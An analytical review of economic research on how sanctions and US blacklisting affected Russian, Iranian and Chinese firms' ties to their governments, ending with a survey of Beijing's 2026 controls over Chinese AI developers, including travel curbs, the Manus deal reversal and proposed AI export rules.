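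The Russian state nationalised Promsvyazbank, a private bank, and then turned it into a lender for the defence industry to offset arms makers' losses from sanctions. In 2018 the bank also extended a credit line to Renova, the group of Viktor Vekselberg, another sanctioned businessman. The case is at the top of the scale of state involvement because the state took command of a company, but it did so to support other firms. The arms makers received loans, and nothing in the example suggests that they gave up control of any decisions in return, though many were probably already doing what the government wanted.

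Company owners sometimes asked the government for help themselves. Leonid Mikhelson, a sanctioned gas producer, reportedly wanted it to help pay for deepwater drilling equipment that would replace American imports.

### What the protection cost

By 2015 the Russian government had begun to put about 1.4 trillion roubles, or 1.2 per cent of GDP, into banks that sanctions had affected directly or indirectly. Other firms and taxpayers paid for this kind of help. Nigmatulina argues that the help also made the economy less productive, because the sanctioned companies already had more capital than they could use well.

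Her slides illustrate the argument with two oil companies and invented numbers. If another unit of capital would produce $5 at state-owned Rosneft and $10 at private Lukoil, moving one unit from Rosneft to Lukoil would raise total output by $5. Protecting Rosneft moves capital the other way and lowers total output. In the data, revenue per unit of capital at sanctioned firms fell by about 10 per cent, mostly at state-owned ones, because their capital grew faster than their sales.

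She put this change into three models of the Russian economy, one of them in two versions, to estimate its effect on total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of capital and labour. The four results were losses of 0.10, 0.10, 0.33 and 1.02 per cent, so the often-quoted "up to 1 per cent" is the highest of the four. But even a small loss of productivity across a whole economy is a large cost for protecting about a thousand firms.

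### Studies that found losses

Ahn and Ludema found that the average sanctioned company lost revenue, more than half of its assets, and about a third of its employees relative to similar firms. Nigmatulina offers two explanations for why their results differ from hers. Ahn and Ludema included companies outside Russia that belonged to sanctioned Russians, and some of these had to close after their assets were frozen. Their data also stopped in 2016, before most of the Russian government's help had taken effect.

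Both explanations are plausible. The Russian government can give a contract to a builder in Moscow, but it can't do much for a holding company in Europe whose bank accounts are blocked. Timing probably mattered too, since Promsvyazbank took on its new role only in 2018. Other research with later data supports this. Gaur, Settles and Väätänen compared 180 sanctioned firms and hundreds of their subsidiaries with more than 36,000 other Russian businesses from 2011 to 2020, and found no lasting harm to revenue or employment (University of Florida, 2023). That result falls between Nigmatulina's large gains and Ahn and Ludema's large losses. A direct test would apply Ahn and Ludema's method only to companies registered in Russia, with data up to 2020.

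Both studies found that strategic firms did better than other sanctioned firms, but they differ on whether the government's help only reduced the losses or more than made up for them. A later version of Ahn and Ludema's paper also reports that losses were larger in industries that depended on Western services. Money can make up for a lost loan fairly easily, but specialist services that nobody in Russia offers are harder to replace.

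*The impact of foreign sanctions on firm performance in Russia* (Huynh, Hoang and Ongena, 2025) found that sanctions harmed firms outside the energy industry, partly by making finance more expensive, but did not affect energy companies. Firms with ties to oligarchs close to Vladimir Putin escaped the harm. The study covers 788 publicly listed firms from 2000 to 2019, according to the authors' column for VoxEU.

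Huynh and his co-authors differ from Nigmatulina mainly in what they count as a sanction. They took their data from a global database of sanctions between countries, while Nigmatulina recorded which firms the US Treasury had targeted and when. Nigmatulina objects that their approach measures how the number of sanctions on Russia affects all listed firms, whether or not a sanction applies to them. The objection describes their approach fairly but doesn't make their result wrong. The two studies are compatible if sanctions hurt Russian business in general while the government looked after the firms the US Treasury had targeted. Both studies also found good outcomes for firms close to the state. It is hard to tell from either study whether officials helped those firms because of the sanctions or would have helped them anyway.

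### Why broader sanctions worked differently

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned the export to Russia of goods that had made up 36 per cent of its imports by value before the war. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Russia's imports of these goods from the sanctioning countries fell by 55 per cent. Russian buyers found routes through third countries, but total imports of the goods still fell by 27 per cent.

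Firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14 per cent of their output, and *Trade Sanctions* also reports declines among companies linked to military supply chains. These firms also sold less to the government. Sanctioned firms had sold more to it between 2014 and 2020, so the direction of state support reversed.

The comparison is imperfect, since the later study covers firms that needed certain goods and the earlier one covers firms on a list. But there are good reasons why shielding might fail in the later case. A government can find contracts for a thousand favoured companies more easily than for everyone who needs a foreign component. It can also print roubles, but that doesn't supply missing machine parts, and a manufacturer without the parts it needs has less to sell to the state.

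Some owners also had alternatives to relying on the Russian government. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research that traced 71 companies controlled by sanctioned oligarchs. The companies kept operating through about 1,800 affiliated entities in 100 countries, and 432 international investors kept investing in them.

Other owners reduced their business in Russia. According to Russia.Post's *Study Explores How Russian Billionaires Have Navigated Sanctions* (2026), nearly 60 per cent of sanctioned billionaires have been selling Russian assets, while about half of all Russian billionaires have expanded at home. This counts against the idea that sanctions drive business owners back to their own state, but it doesn't show that the owners became independent of it. Some may have sold because officials or better-connected rivals wanted their assets, and others may have passed shares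 to associates so that their companies would escape the sanctions.

### Iran

The evidence from Iran is thinner and comes partly from share prices. Draca and colleagues (2017), whose work Ahn and Ludema summarise, studied companies on the Tehran Stock Exchange during the Geneva talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. When negotiators made a breakthrough, shares in firms linked to sanctioned entities rose significantly.

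If the Iranian government had fully compensated these firms, their shareholders would have had little to gain from sanctions relief. The rise in their share prices suggests that investors thought sanctions had cost the firms more than the state had given back. It could also mean that investors expected well-connected companies to get the best deals once foreign trade resumed. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, so the rise doesn't show who makes the firms' decisions.

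Haidar's 2017 study of trade records, also covered in Ahn and Ludema's survey, found that exporters coped with the 2008 sanctions on Iran's non-oil exports by redirecting goods to other destinations. Nigmatulina found something similar in Russia, where sanctioned exporters increased their revenue by more than other sanctioned firms did. Haidar's data end in 2011, however, before the much harsher oil and financial sanctions of 2012.

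The companies run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the armed forces with a large business empire, were already under military command. If they grew because sanctions drove out foreign competitors, the state would control more of the economy without gaining new power over any private firm. The same reasoning applies to Russia's state-owned companies, which had the largest gains in Nigmatulina's data.

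### Money and command

These economists measured almost entirely sums of money and numbers of employees, but Nigmatulina's estimates allow a rough check on firms' dependence on the state. After sanctions, the value of firms' government contracts rose by 31 per cent and their total revenue by 20 per cent. If both figures described the same firms, the state's share of revenue would have grown by about a tenth, for example from 30 per cent to about 33 per cent. That is a small change, and the margin of error on the contract figure alone is about twice the gap between the two figures. Dependence may have grown much more at particular firms, especially those that lost their foreign lenders, but averages don't show differences between firms.

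To find out whether sanctions led to closer state control, a researcher would have to use board appointments, court cases and the terms of government contracts to check whether officials intervened in firms more often afterwards. A large contract awarded to a sanctioned company isn't enough evidence, because the company may have obeyed officials in return for protection or may simply have been the government's preferred builder.

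## Did American blacklisting bring Chinese technology firms closer to their state?

When the US government puts a Chinese firm on the Entity List, Chinese officials tend to help the firm's whole industry. Li, then a doctoral student in government at Harvard, concluded this after tracking the 270 Chinese firms that the United States had blacklisted by April 2022 and 4,655 of their competitors. Economists have also measured how blacklisting affected firms' research, sales and assets, but they disagree about much of it. There is much better evidence about what officials gave these firms than about what officials could then demand of them.

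### Help for the competitors

Li counted a company as a competitor of a blacklisted firm if the two had bid for the same contracts, held similar specialised certificates, faced each other in a lawsuit, or sold very similar products. The competitors included state-owned companies, private companies, joint ventures and foreign firms. Li then collected records of about 660,000 government contracts, 39,700 subsidies and 980,000 patents.

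Li counts a firm as "affected" once the United States blacklists one of its rivals. Until then, the firm serves as a comparison for firms already affected, in what economists call a staggered design.

Affected firms won about 14.2 more government contracts within two years. The patent office also handled their applications about 20 per cent faster and approved more of them. The speed-up applied to utility patents, which cover how a product works, not to patents on its appearance.

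Competitors make up about 95 per cent of the firms in this comparison, so the figure of 14.2 contracts mostly reflects them and does not measure the reward a typical blacklisted company received. Li found much the same result after dropping the blacklisted firms, and the slides give no separate contract figure for those firms.

This help for competitors suggests industrial policy, because a government mainly protecting its political favourites would have little reason to strengthen their rivals. The subsidies fit a similar pattern, since the extra $14.4 million for each publicly traded blacklisted firm came mainly through industrial policy programmes. Both state-owned and private firms received more after blacklisting, while joint ventures did not.

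Supply problems could also explain the contracts. A city government might have stopped buying American equipment because it feared that supplies would be cut off, or switched to a competitor because the blacklisted firm could no longer get parts. In both cases, Chinese firms would have won more contracts even if nobody had decided to support them. The faster patents are harder to explain by supply problems, since the patent office wasn't buying equipment.

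Li also found that affected firms signed more contracts with other companies, and argues that government support reassured private customers. If a firm's private sales grow along with its government sales, the state's share of its business may not rise, and the firm may not become more dependent on the state. It benefits from the state's policy but still has other customers if officials ask for something it doesn't want to give.

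The study's main weakness is that blacklisting eventually affected every firm in it. The comparison group shrinks as the United States targets more industries, and the last industries targeted have nothing to be compared with. The firms not yet affected are also an odd comparison group, because they work in fields that the United States was about to target. Li's estimates are too low if Chinese officials expected this and began helping those firms early, and too high if the United States started with the industries where Chinese support was already growing fastest.

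The figures above come from slides that Li presented in 2023, and the exact amounts should be treated as provisional. A later version of the research, in Li's Harvard dissertation *Navigating Weaponized Trade* (2025), uses data on 845,000 subsidies and 2.3 million government purchases up to 2023. It finds that the Chinese government subsidised both blacklisted firms and comparable firms in the same industries, whereas in the slides subsidies had looked like an extra benefit for blacklisted firms. The later result strengthens the industrial policy explanation.

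The Chinese government has responded with money to American tariffs as well as to blacklisting. Bernard, Li and Zu (2025) found that, during the tariff war, publicly traded Chinese firms more exposed to American tariffs received larger subsidies, about 7.7 per cent more for each standard deviation of exposure. Tariffs apply to types of goods, so American officials had not picked out these firms by name. A subsidy to a blacklisted firm may therefore reflect a general policy of softening the effects of American trade measures rather than a special relationship with the state.

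### What the blacklisted firms received

The most careful estimate of subsidies to the blacklisted firms themselves is in Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025). They studied manufacturers and information technology firms on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. They estimated each firm's chance of being blacklisted from its productivity, its capital per worker, its past subsidies and whether the state owned a share in it. They then paired each blacklisted firm with one that was not blacklisted but had nearly the same estimated chance, and compared how the two changed.

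As in Li's data, firms that already received larger subsidies were more likely to be blacklisted, so a fair comparison requires pairing them with similar firms that were not blacklisted. Subsidies to blacklisted firms rose by about 23 per cent relative to their matches.

The size of the increase depended on how strictly the United States treated the firm. American officials apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for most Chinese firms on the list, but they review applications for some firms case by case. Firms that faced a presumption of denial received significantly more in subsidies. Firms with case-by-case review built up their inventories instead, probably because they could still buy American goods and feared they soon couldn't.

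This looks like shielding, since the firms that stood to lose most got the most help. It is compatible with Li's finding about competitors, because a government can support a whole industry and give extra help to its worst-hit firms.

The rise in subsidies appeared only in the year of the blacklisting. A single payment gives officials less leverage than a grant that a company must reapply for every year. But Hayakawa and Yang could follow firms for only one year after that, so they can't rule out that larger or more regular help came later.

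### Why the studies disagree about the damage

A firm has more reason to turn to its government if blacklisting hurts it badly, but economists disagree about how much it hurts. In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found that blacklisted firms applied for fewer patents. In the preliminary Peking University paper *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) found that they applied for more. Findings on spending and sales also vary.

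| Study | Blacklisted firms in the study | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Firms with several years of patenting, blacklisted from 2013 to 2019 | Patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded firms, blacklisted from 2018 to 2022 | No clear change in research spending |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | A few dozen publicly traded firms | Patents and research spending both rose |
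| Albertson and colleagues | 149 public and private firms | Revenue fell by 58%, staff by 33% and assets by 36% |

The first two results in the table are compatible because research spending is what a firm puts in, while patents are part of what it gets out. Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline in patents came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. After blacklisting, these firms had fewer American inventors on their patents. Such a firm could spend as much on research as before and still produce fewer patents. Firms with no American partners did not patent less, and may have patented a little more.

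Liu, Ruan and Zheng disagree with Hayakawa and Yang more directly, because both teams studied research spending at publicly traded firms. The results may differ partly because Liu, Ruan and Zheng measured the change in yuan, and the blacklisted firms spent much more, averaging 684 million yuan a year against 199 million for other firms. If every firm raised its spending by 40 per cent, the blacklisted firms would add an average of about 274 million yuan and the others about 80 million. In a simple comparison in yuan, blacklisting would then appear to have raised spending by about 194 million, even though both groups had grown at the same rate. Liu, Ruan and Zheng's two estimates of the effect are 195 million and 248 million. Their adjustments for firms' characteristics may remove some of this problem, but Hayakawa and Yang mostly avoid it by comparing proportional changes between similar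 firms.

The increase in patents has a related problem, because Liu, Ruan and Zheng adjust for industry averages but not for fixed differences between firms. Blacklisted firms averaged 32 patent applications a year and other firms about 16. If American officials tend to blacklist the most inventive company in an industry, that company will look inventive afterwards too. Cao and colleagues compare each firm with its own past, so their result is more convincing on this point.

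Several earlier studies found that blacklisted firms' research spending rose as a share of their assets, and concluded that the firms were putting more effort into research. Hayakawa and Yang suggest that the assets may have shrunk instead. For example, a firm with assets of 10 billion yuan and a research budget of 500 million spends 5 per cent of its assets on research. If its assets fall by 6 per cent, the decline Hayakawa and Yang found, the share rises to 5.3 per cent without any extra research spending. The finding that assets fell is somewhat fragile, since it was no longer statistically clear when they used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method.

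Even so, a 6 per cent fall in assets is much smaller than the 36 per cent that Albertson and colleagues found. Hayakawa and Yang's figure is for the first year, while Albertson and colleagues averaged over five years and found that the damage grew. Revenue was 35 per cent lower in the first year and 82 per cent lower by the fifth, although the fifth-year figure covers only firms that the United States blacklisted before 2020. The firms in Albertson and colleagues' sample were also different. They had about 640 employees on average, and a company of that size probably has fewer ways to replace an American supplier than a large company on the Shanghai exchange. Hayakawa and Yang also counted sister companies of blacklisted firms as blacklisted, even though the rules don't automatically cover them. Including those companies would make the average harm look smaller.

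The blacklisted firms that Albertson and colleagues studied shrank without becoming clearly less solvent or less profitable. They used up cash, and their short-term liabilities fell by 42 per cent. In Russia, by contrast, sanctioned firms borrowed more after 2014. If Chinese state banks had been rescuing the blacklisted firms with loans, the firms' debts would probably have fallen less. Computer and electronics firms showed some signs of protection, as their assets and liabilities did not clearly change even though their revenue fell fast. Albertson and colleagues suggest state support as one possible reason, but they didn't measure subsidies.

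The sample also leaves out firms with fewer than three years of data after blacklisting. Some of these firms may have closed, and state-owned groups may have taken over others. The data would miss these takeovers, which would be the clearest cases of a sanction tying a company to the state.

### Where firms found replacements

A blacklisted company can often replace an American supplier with a Chinese one, without turning to its government. Liu, Ruan and Zheng looked at share prices in the eleven trading days around each blacklisting. Shares in the blacklisted firms' Chinese suppliers gained about 3.5 per cent more than the method predicted, while shares in their American suppliers lost about 2.7 per cent. Investors apparently expected Chinese companies to take over the Americans' business.

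Switching from American to Chinese suppliers can give the Chinese government more power over a company, even without a subsidy or a contract. Chinese officials have little power over an American supplier, which answers to American law, but they could press a supplier in Shenzhen to stop deliveries to a customer that displeased them. The share prices don't show that officials have done this, but a company with only Chinese suppliers is more exposed to such pressure.

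Some of the replacements were foreign. Cao and colleagues found that blacklisted firms as a group worked less with American inventors and more with inventors in places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But the firms that had worked with Americans before blacklisting worked more with European inventors afterward, and less with inventors elsewhere in Asia. Their patenting still declined, so the new European partners apparently did not make up for the American ones.

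An older American restriction had a different effect. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 rule that limited sales to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. The US government had planned to control 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review, so the researchers could compare firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported the dropped ones. Research spending at the affected firms rose by 49.1 per cent and patenting by 41.3 per cent, and these increases were mostly at firms that the state did not own.

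The 2007 rule restricted products rather than named companies, so an affected firm could still buy other American goods, work with American inventors and borrow abroad without a stigma. Most of its foreign partners could still help it solve the technical problems the rule created. Blacklisting can take away those partners too, which may be why it did less for innovation. Private firms' response to the 2007 rule also suggests that Chinese companies can put a lot of their own effort into overcoming an American restriction, and that more research after a restriction is not by itself a sign of state direction.

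### Huawei after 2019

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and smartphones, is the best-known company on the Entity List. The United States added it in May 2019, along with 68 of its affiliates outside America. Google could no longer provide its services for new Huawei phones, and Huawei developed its own operating system. From 2020, American rules also cut Huawei off from the best chips made by manufacturers in third countries, such as TSMC.

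The restrictions discouraged even suppliers they didn't directly target. According to a VoxEU column, exports by Huawei's suppliers in Japan fell in 2020, especially to unaffiliated firms in China, even though Japan did not export the most advanced chips. Banks and suppliers had been similarly cautious towards companies connected with sanctioned Russian firms.

Huawei's sales and profits suffered, but its research budget kept growing. Hayakawa and Yang report that it rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 131.6 billion in 2019 and 161.5 billion in 2022. The budget had already risen by 70 per cent between 2015 and 2018, before the blacklisting. After a large jump in 2019, it grew more slowly than before, by 23 per cent between 2019 and 2022. The growth therefore does not prove that sanctions made Huawei more innovative, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

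The spending figures don't show whether the Chinese government paid for research that Huawei could no longer afford. They would look the same if Huawei had instead used its savings, borrowed money or cut other costs. The studies of publicly traded firms can't settle the question either, because Huawei isn't publicly traded.

The state's involvement is easier to see in the case of Honor, the cheaper phone brand that Huawei sold in November 2020 so that Honor could buy parts again. The buyers included a company owned by the Shenzhen city government. American pressure thus led fairly directly to partial state ownership of a former Huawei business, though the sale did not give the city a say in Huawei itself.

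Outsiders were disputing who really controls Huawei long before 2019. Its employees formally own it through a trade union committee, an arrangement that predates the blacklisting and so can't be a result of it. Showing that American pressure brought Huawei under closer state control would require a decision that officials imposed after May 2019 and could not have imposed before. Neither the research budget nor the sale of Honor is such a decision.

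Huawei also sought support outside China. In another part of the dissertation, Li used data on 41,256 partnerships between companies from 1997 to 2024 and found that sanctioned foreign firms form new supply partnerships that tie their interests to those of American companies. The American partners then lobby more on issues that matter to the sanctioned firm. Li's case study is Huawei, which also changed its business strategy and political activity in Europe. Huawei would have had less reason to do this if it had relied entirely on Beijing for protection.

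### Who gained a say in decisions

Li, Hayakawa and Yang, Cao and colleagues and Albertson and colleagues did not measure whether blacklisting gave Chinese officials more power to block a company's product releases or choose its next chief executive.

Some of the data needed to answer this question already exist. Hayakawa and Yang recorded whether the state owned a share in each firm, but they used this only to match similar firms for comparison. A researcher could use the same pairs to test whether the state was more likely to buy shares in a firm after the United States blacklisted it. A purchase would not prove control, since a state fund may only want a return, but it would be stronger evidence of control than a subsidy.

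Board appointments would be more informative. Publicly traded companies name their directors and describe their careers, so a researcher could count how many came from ministries, state-owned companies or the armed forces before and after blacklisting. But a company may appoint a former official to get help from the government, not because the government insisted. Knowing who nominated the director and whether the company's owners could have refused would help tell these cases apart.

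A special state share, often called a golden share, is less ambiguous. The state takes a small stake, sometimes only 1 per cent, with the right to name a director or veto certain decisions. The size of the stake has almost no bearing on its importance, so a researcher would have to read the company's articles of association to find out what powers it gives the state.

Many Chinese companies have a Communist Party committee, and some of these committees do little beyond organising meetings for members, so the existence of one is weak evidence of control. It would be much stronger evidence if a company changed its rules to require managers to consult the committee before major decisions. If blacklisted firms made that change more often than similar firms that were not blacklisted in the same years, it would suggest that American pressure had contributed. The comparison is essential because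 the Party could have been extending its role in all large companies at the time.

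## How has the Chinese state's hold on its AI developers changed?

During 2026 the Chinese government began deciding whether leading AI staff at private companies could travel abroad. It also made Meta give up a start-up it had bought, and proposed export controls on AI technology. Private entrepreneurs founded most of the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance. Almost all of the new powers let officials stop a company or its staff from doing something, and there is much less evidence that officials tell developers what to build. Some of the evidence comes from published rules, but much comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg or Reuters.

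### Chips, listings and distillation

The US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several changes of direction in that policy. Chinese companies could still rent these chips in data centres abroad, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now limits this. It requires exporters to get a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

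The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with about the same score, so even a fairly cheap training run from two years ago would be well over the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Reuters reported that Moonshot is exposed to the rule, but the rule is too new to have visibly affected anyone's releases.

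The best-documented delay is older and has two causes. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had postponed the successor to its R1 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use instead of Nvidia's. A month later the same newspaper reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. American controls made good chips scarce, and Chinese officials added to the scarcity to build up domestic suppliers. If the second report is right, Chinese officials can also veto what private companies buy.

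There is little sign that being placed on the Entity List has slowed Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad. Eighteen months after the listing, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model as close to the leading American models at a fraction of their cost.

Distillation may be one reason Chinese developers have kept up. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes millions of requests to models such as Claude and GPT, many sent through resellers that hide who the customer is. The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from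 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Some of the advisory's dates can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the two American models came out that August and September. DeepSeek may have used the American models for later versions of V3.

The agencies say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that the government directed them. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry was supporting the developers in public, which required little of it.

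The advisory recommends that American companies detect suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers they get. If this works, Chinese developers will lose a cheap substitute for computing power while the November rule makes computing power harder to rent.

### What the government has done

The table uses the five-step scale of support, dependence, oversight, veto, and ownership or command.

| Measure and target | Date | Legal basis | Step | Evidence |
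|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel approval for leading AI staff and some relatives | Staff from early 2026, relatives by September | No published rule identified | Veto | Unnamed sources |
| Exit bans for people suspected of breaking technology export rules | 15 September 2026 | State Council regulation | Veto | Published rule |
| Order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus | April 2026 | National security, probably under foreign investment review | Veto | The companies complied |
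| Limits on American investment in sensitive start-ups | 2026 | Unclear | Veto | Unnamed sources |
| State money in venture funding | Rising share since 2021 | None needed | Support, perhaps dependence | Industry data |
| Talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai on foreign access to top models | June and July 2026 | None yet | Veto, if adopted | Unnamed sources |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Proposed 16 October 2026 | Export control catalogue | Oversight for most, veto for some | Published draft |
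| Inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot | Reported September 2026 | Not reported | Oversight | Second-hand report |

### Who may travel

Chinese officials have long controlled foreign travel by executives of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics. In 2026 they extended these controls to private AI companies. Some top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval before they go abroad, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

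By late September the authorities had extended the travel curbs to the spouses and children of people whose work officials consider vital to state security, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said these relatives need approval even for short trips. An executive whose children have to stay in China has a strong reason to come back, which may be the purpose. Bloomberg added that this is not a complete travel ban, and that it isn't clear whether the rule covers the families of everyone whose own travel is restricted.

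The sources said officials want to keep technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States, and that Meta's purchase of Manus had made them more worried about this. Everything known about the approval system comes from unnamed people, though they describe it in some detail and Bloomberg has reported on it more than once.

The exit bans now have a firmer legal basis. Premier Li Qiang signed a regulation, effective 15 September, that allows officials to stop people from leaving the country if they may have broken technology export rules and so put China's industry or technology at risk. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) cites the state-run China Daily for this provision. Xinhua's official summary, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), mostly covers safety warnings for tourists and says only that the regulation "refines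 restrictive measures". China's immigration agency denied that the rules would restrict normal travel, in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026).

An exit ban requires at least a suspected breach of the rules, while an engineer who has done nothing wrong may still need travel approval. The two restrictions could overlap more if the government puts more AI technology under export control, because more of what an engineer might do for a foreign employer would then count as a breach.

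The travel policy may have a downside for the government, because ambitious researchers could leave early in their careers, before they are important enough to be on a list. Bloomberg raised this possibility, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian report.

### Manus and foreign money

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. In 2025 its maker, Butterfly Effect, raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. The company then closed its offices in Beijing and Wuhan, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. The move let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). American pressure had therefore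 helped drive the company away from China rather than closer to its government.

Meta bought Manus at the end of December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) gives national security as the reason. The commission helps run China's security review of foreign investment, so the 2021 rules for that review are the most likely legal basis.

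Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told users that it was returning to independent operation and would delete some of their data.

The Chinese government vetoed the sale of Manus but did not nationalise the company. The veto was unusually strong because officials used it months after the sale had gone through, against an American buyer and a company based in Singapore. Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it is not a frontier developer, and the veto matters to frontier developers mainly as a warning that moving abroad may not put a company beyond the Chinese government's reach. According to Reuters' sources, officials have also investigated other AI start-ups that left China,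 to see whether they broke export control laws.

The evidence for wider limits on American investment is weaker. Bloomberg reported that after the Manus deal the Chinese government took steps to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology. One Reuters source said officials had raised the possibility of restricting who can fund Chinese AI start-ups. However, in early June the government published rules tightening its control of overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data.

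### State money in AI companies

The Chinese state has become by far the country's largest source of venture funding. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021, according to Zerone data reported in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). The figures cover all industries, not only AI.

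The state's share of investment can rise without the state investing more. Suppose that in 2021 the state had committed 79 billion yuan and private investors 21 billion. If the state's amount stayed the same and the private amount fell to 9 billion, the state's share would rise from 79 to about 90 per cent. Chen reports that the government has expanded its role, but also that Western investors and wealthy Chinese individuals have withdrawn. Both changes leave start-ups with fewer alternatives to state money. American limits on investment in Chinese AI probably contributed to this.

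Among frontier developers, Chen names the state as an investor in both DeepSeek and Zhipu. Zhipu's case is easier to follow. In March 2025, about two months after BIS put it on the Entity List, Zhipu announced investments totalling about 1.8 billion yuan from state-backed companies in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Zhipu might well have received this money without the listing, even though the investments look like an effort to shield it. State funds had invested in Zhipu before the listing, and after DeepSeek's success that January many Chinese cities wanted an AI company of their own.

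Money from three rival cities may also give the state less control than the same amount from one ministry. A city that invests to attract jobs and offices has different aims from a security agency, and might oppose restrictions that would lower the value of its shares.

In 2021 a company owned by state bodies took a golden share, a small stake with larger powers, in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. It got 1 per cent of the subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. The subsidiary holds licences for ByteDance's Chinese news and video apps, so the government's main interest was probably in what those apps show to the public. The arrangement also predates both the chip controls and ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. It gives the state inside knowledge of the company that it doesn't have at every developer, but it isn't evidence that pressure on Chinese AI led the state to take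 a stake.

### Models that leave the country

In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including some unreleased ones. Three unnamed people described the talks to Reuters. Two said the limits could cover both closed and more open models, though perhaps only future ones. One said officials had discussed making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under China's national security law.

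Two of the sources said officials were very worried that Mythos, an Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, could find weaknesses in Chinese software and that the US government might use it against China. This fear of a foreign rival's capabilities counts as outside pressure, but restricting exports of Chinese models would not protect Chinese software from Mythos. Export restrictions make more sense as a way to keep rivals from learning how Chinese models work, or to keep similar Chinese tools from people who would misuse them.

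On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a much milder proposal. It would add 23 AI technologies, including some related to large models, agents and computing clusters, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The draft covers deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. It exempts access through websites, apps and application programming interfaces, which let other companies' software use a model, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A business in Brazil could therefore keep sending questions to a DeepSeek model on a Chinese server, but DeepSeek might need a licence to install the same model on the business's own machines.

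The draft would ban the export of core technology from models trained on key sensitive national data, and from agents that serve national defence, critical information systems or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI systems writing malicious software to attack infrastructure. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reported the ministry's statement that updates to the export-control catalogue have been routine since 2001 and that this one targets no particular country. But the catalogue has played a part in China's rivalry with the United States. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok, the Chinese government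 added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave officials a veto over the sale of the technology behind the app.

The draft rules exempt technology that is already public through open releases or academic papers. The exemption doesn't cover the release of a new model, which isn't public until its developer releases it. Officials have promised automatic licences for open-source releases, and exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day the draft appeared. On 22 October a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

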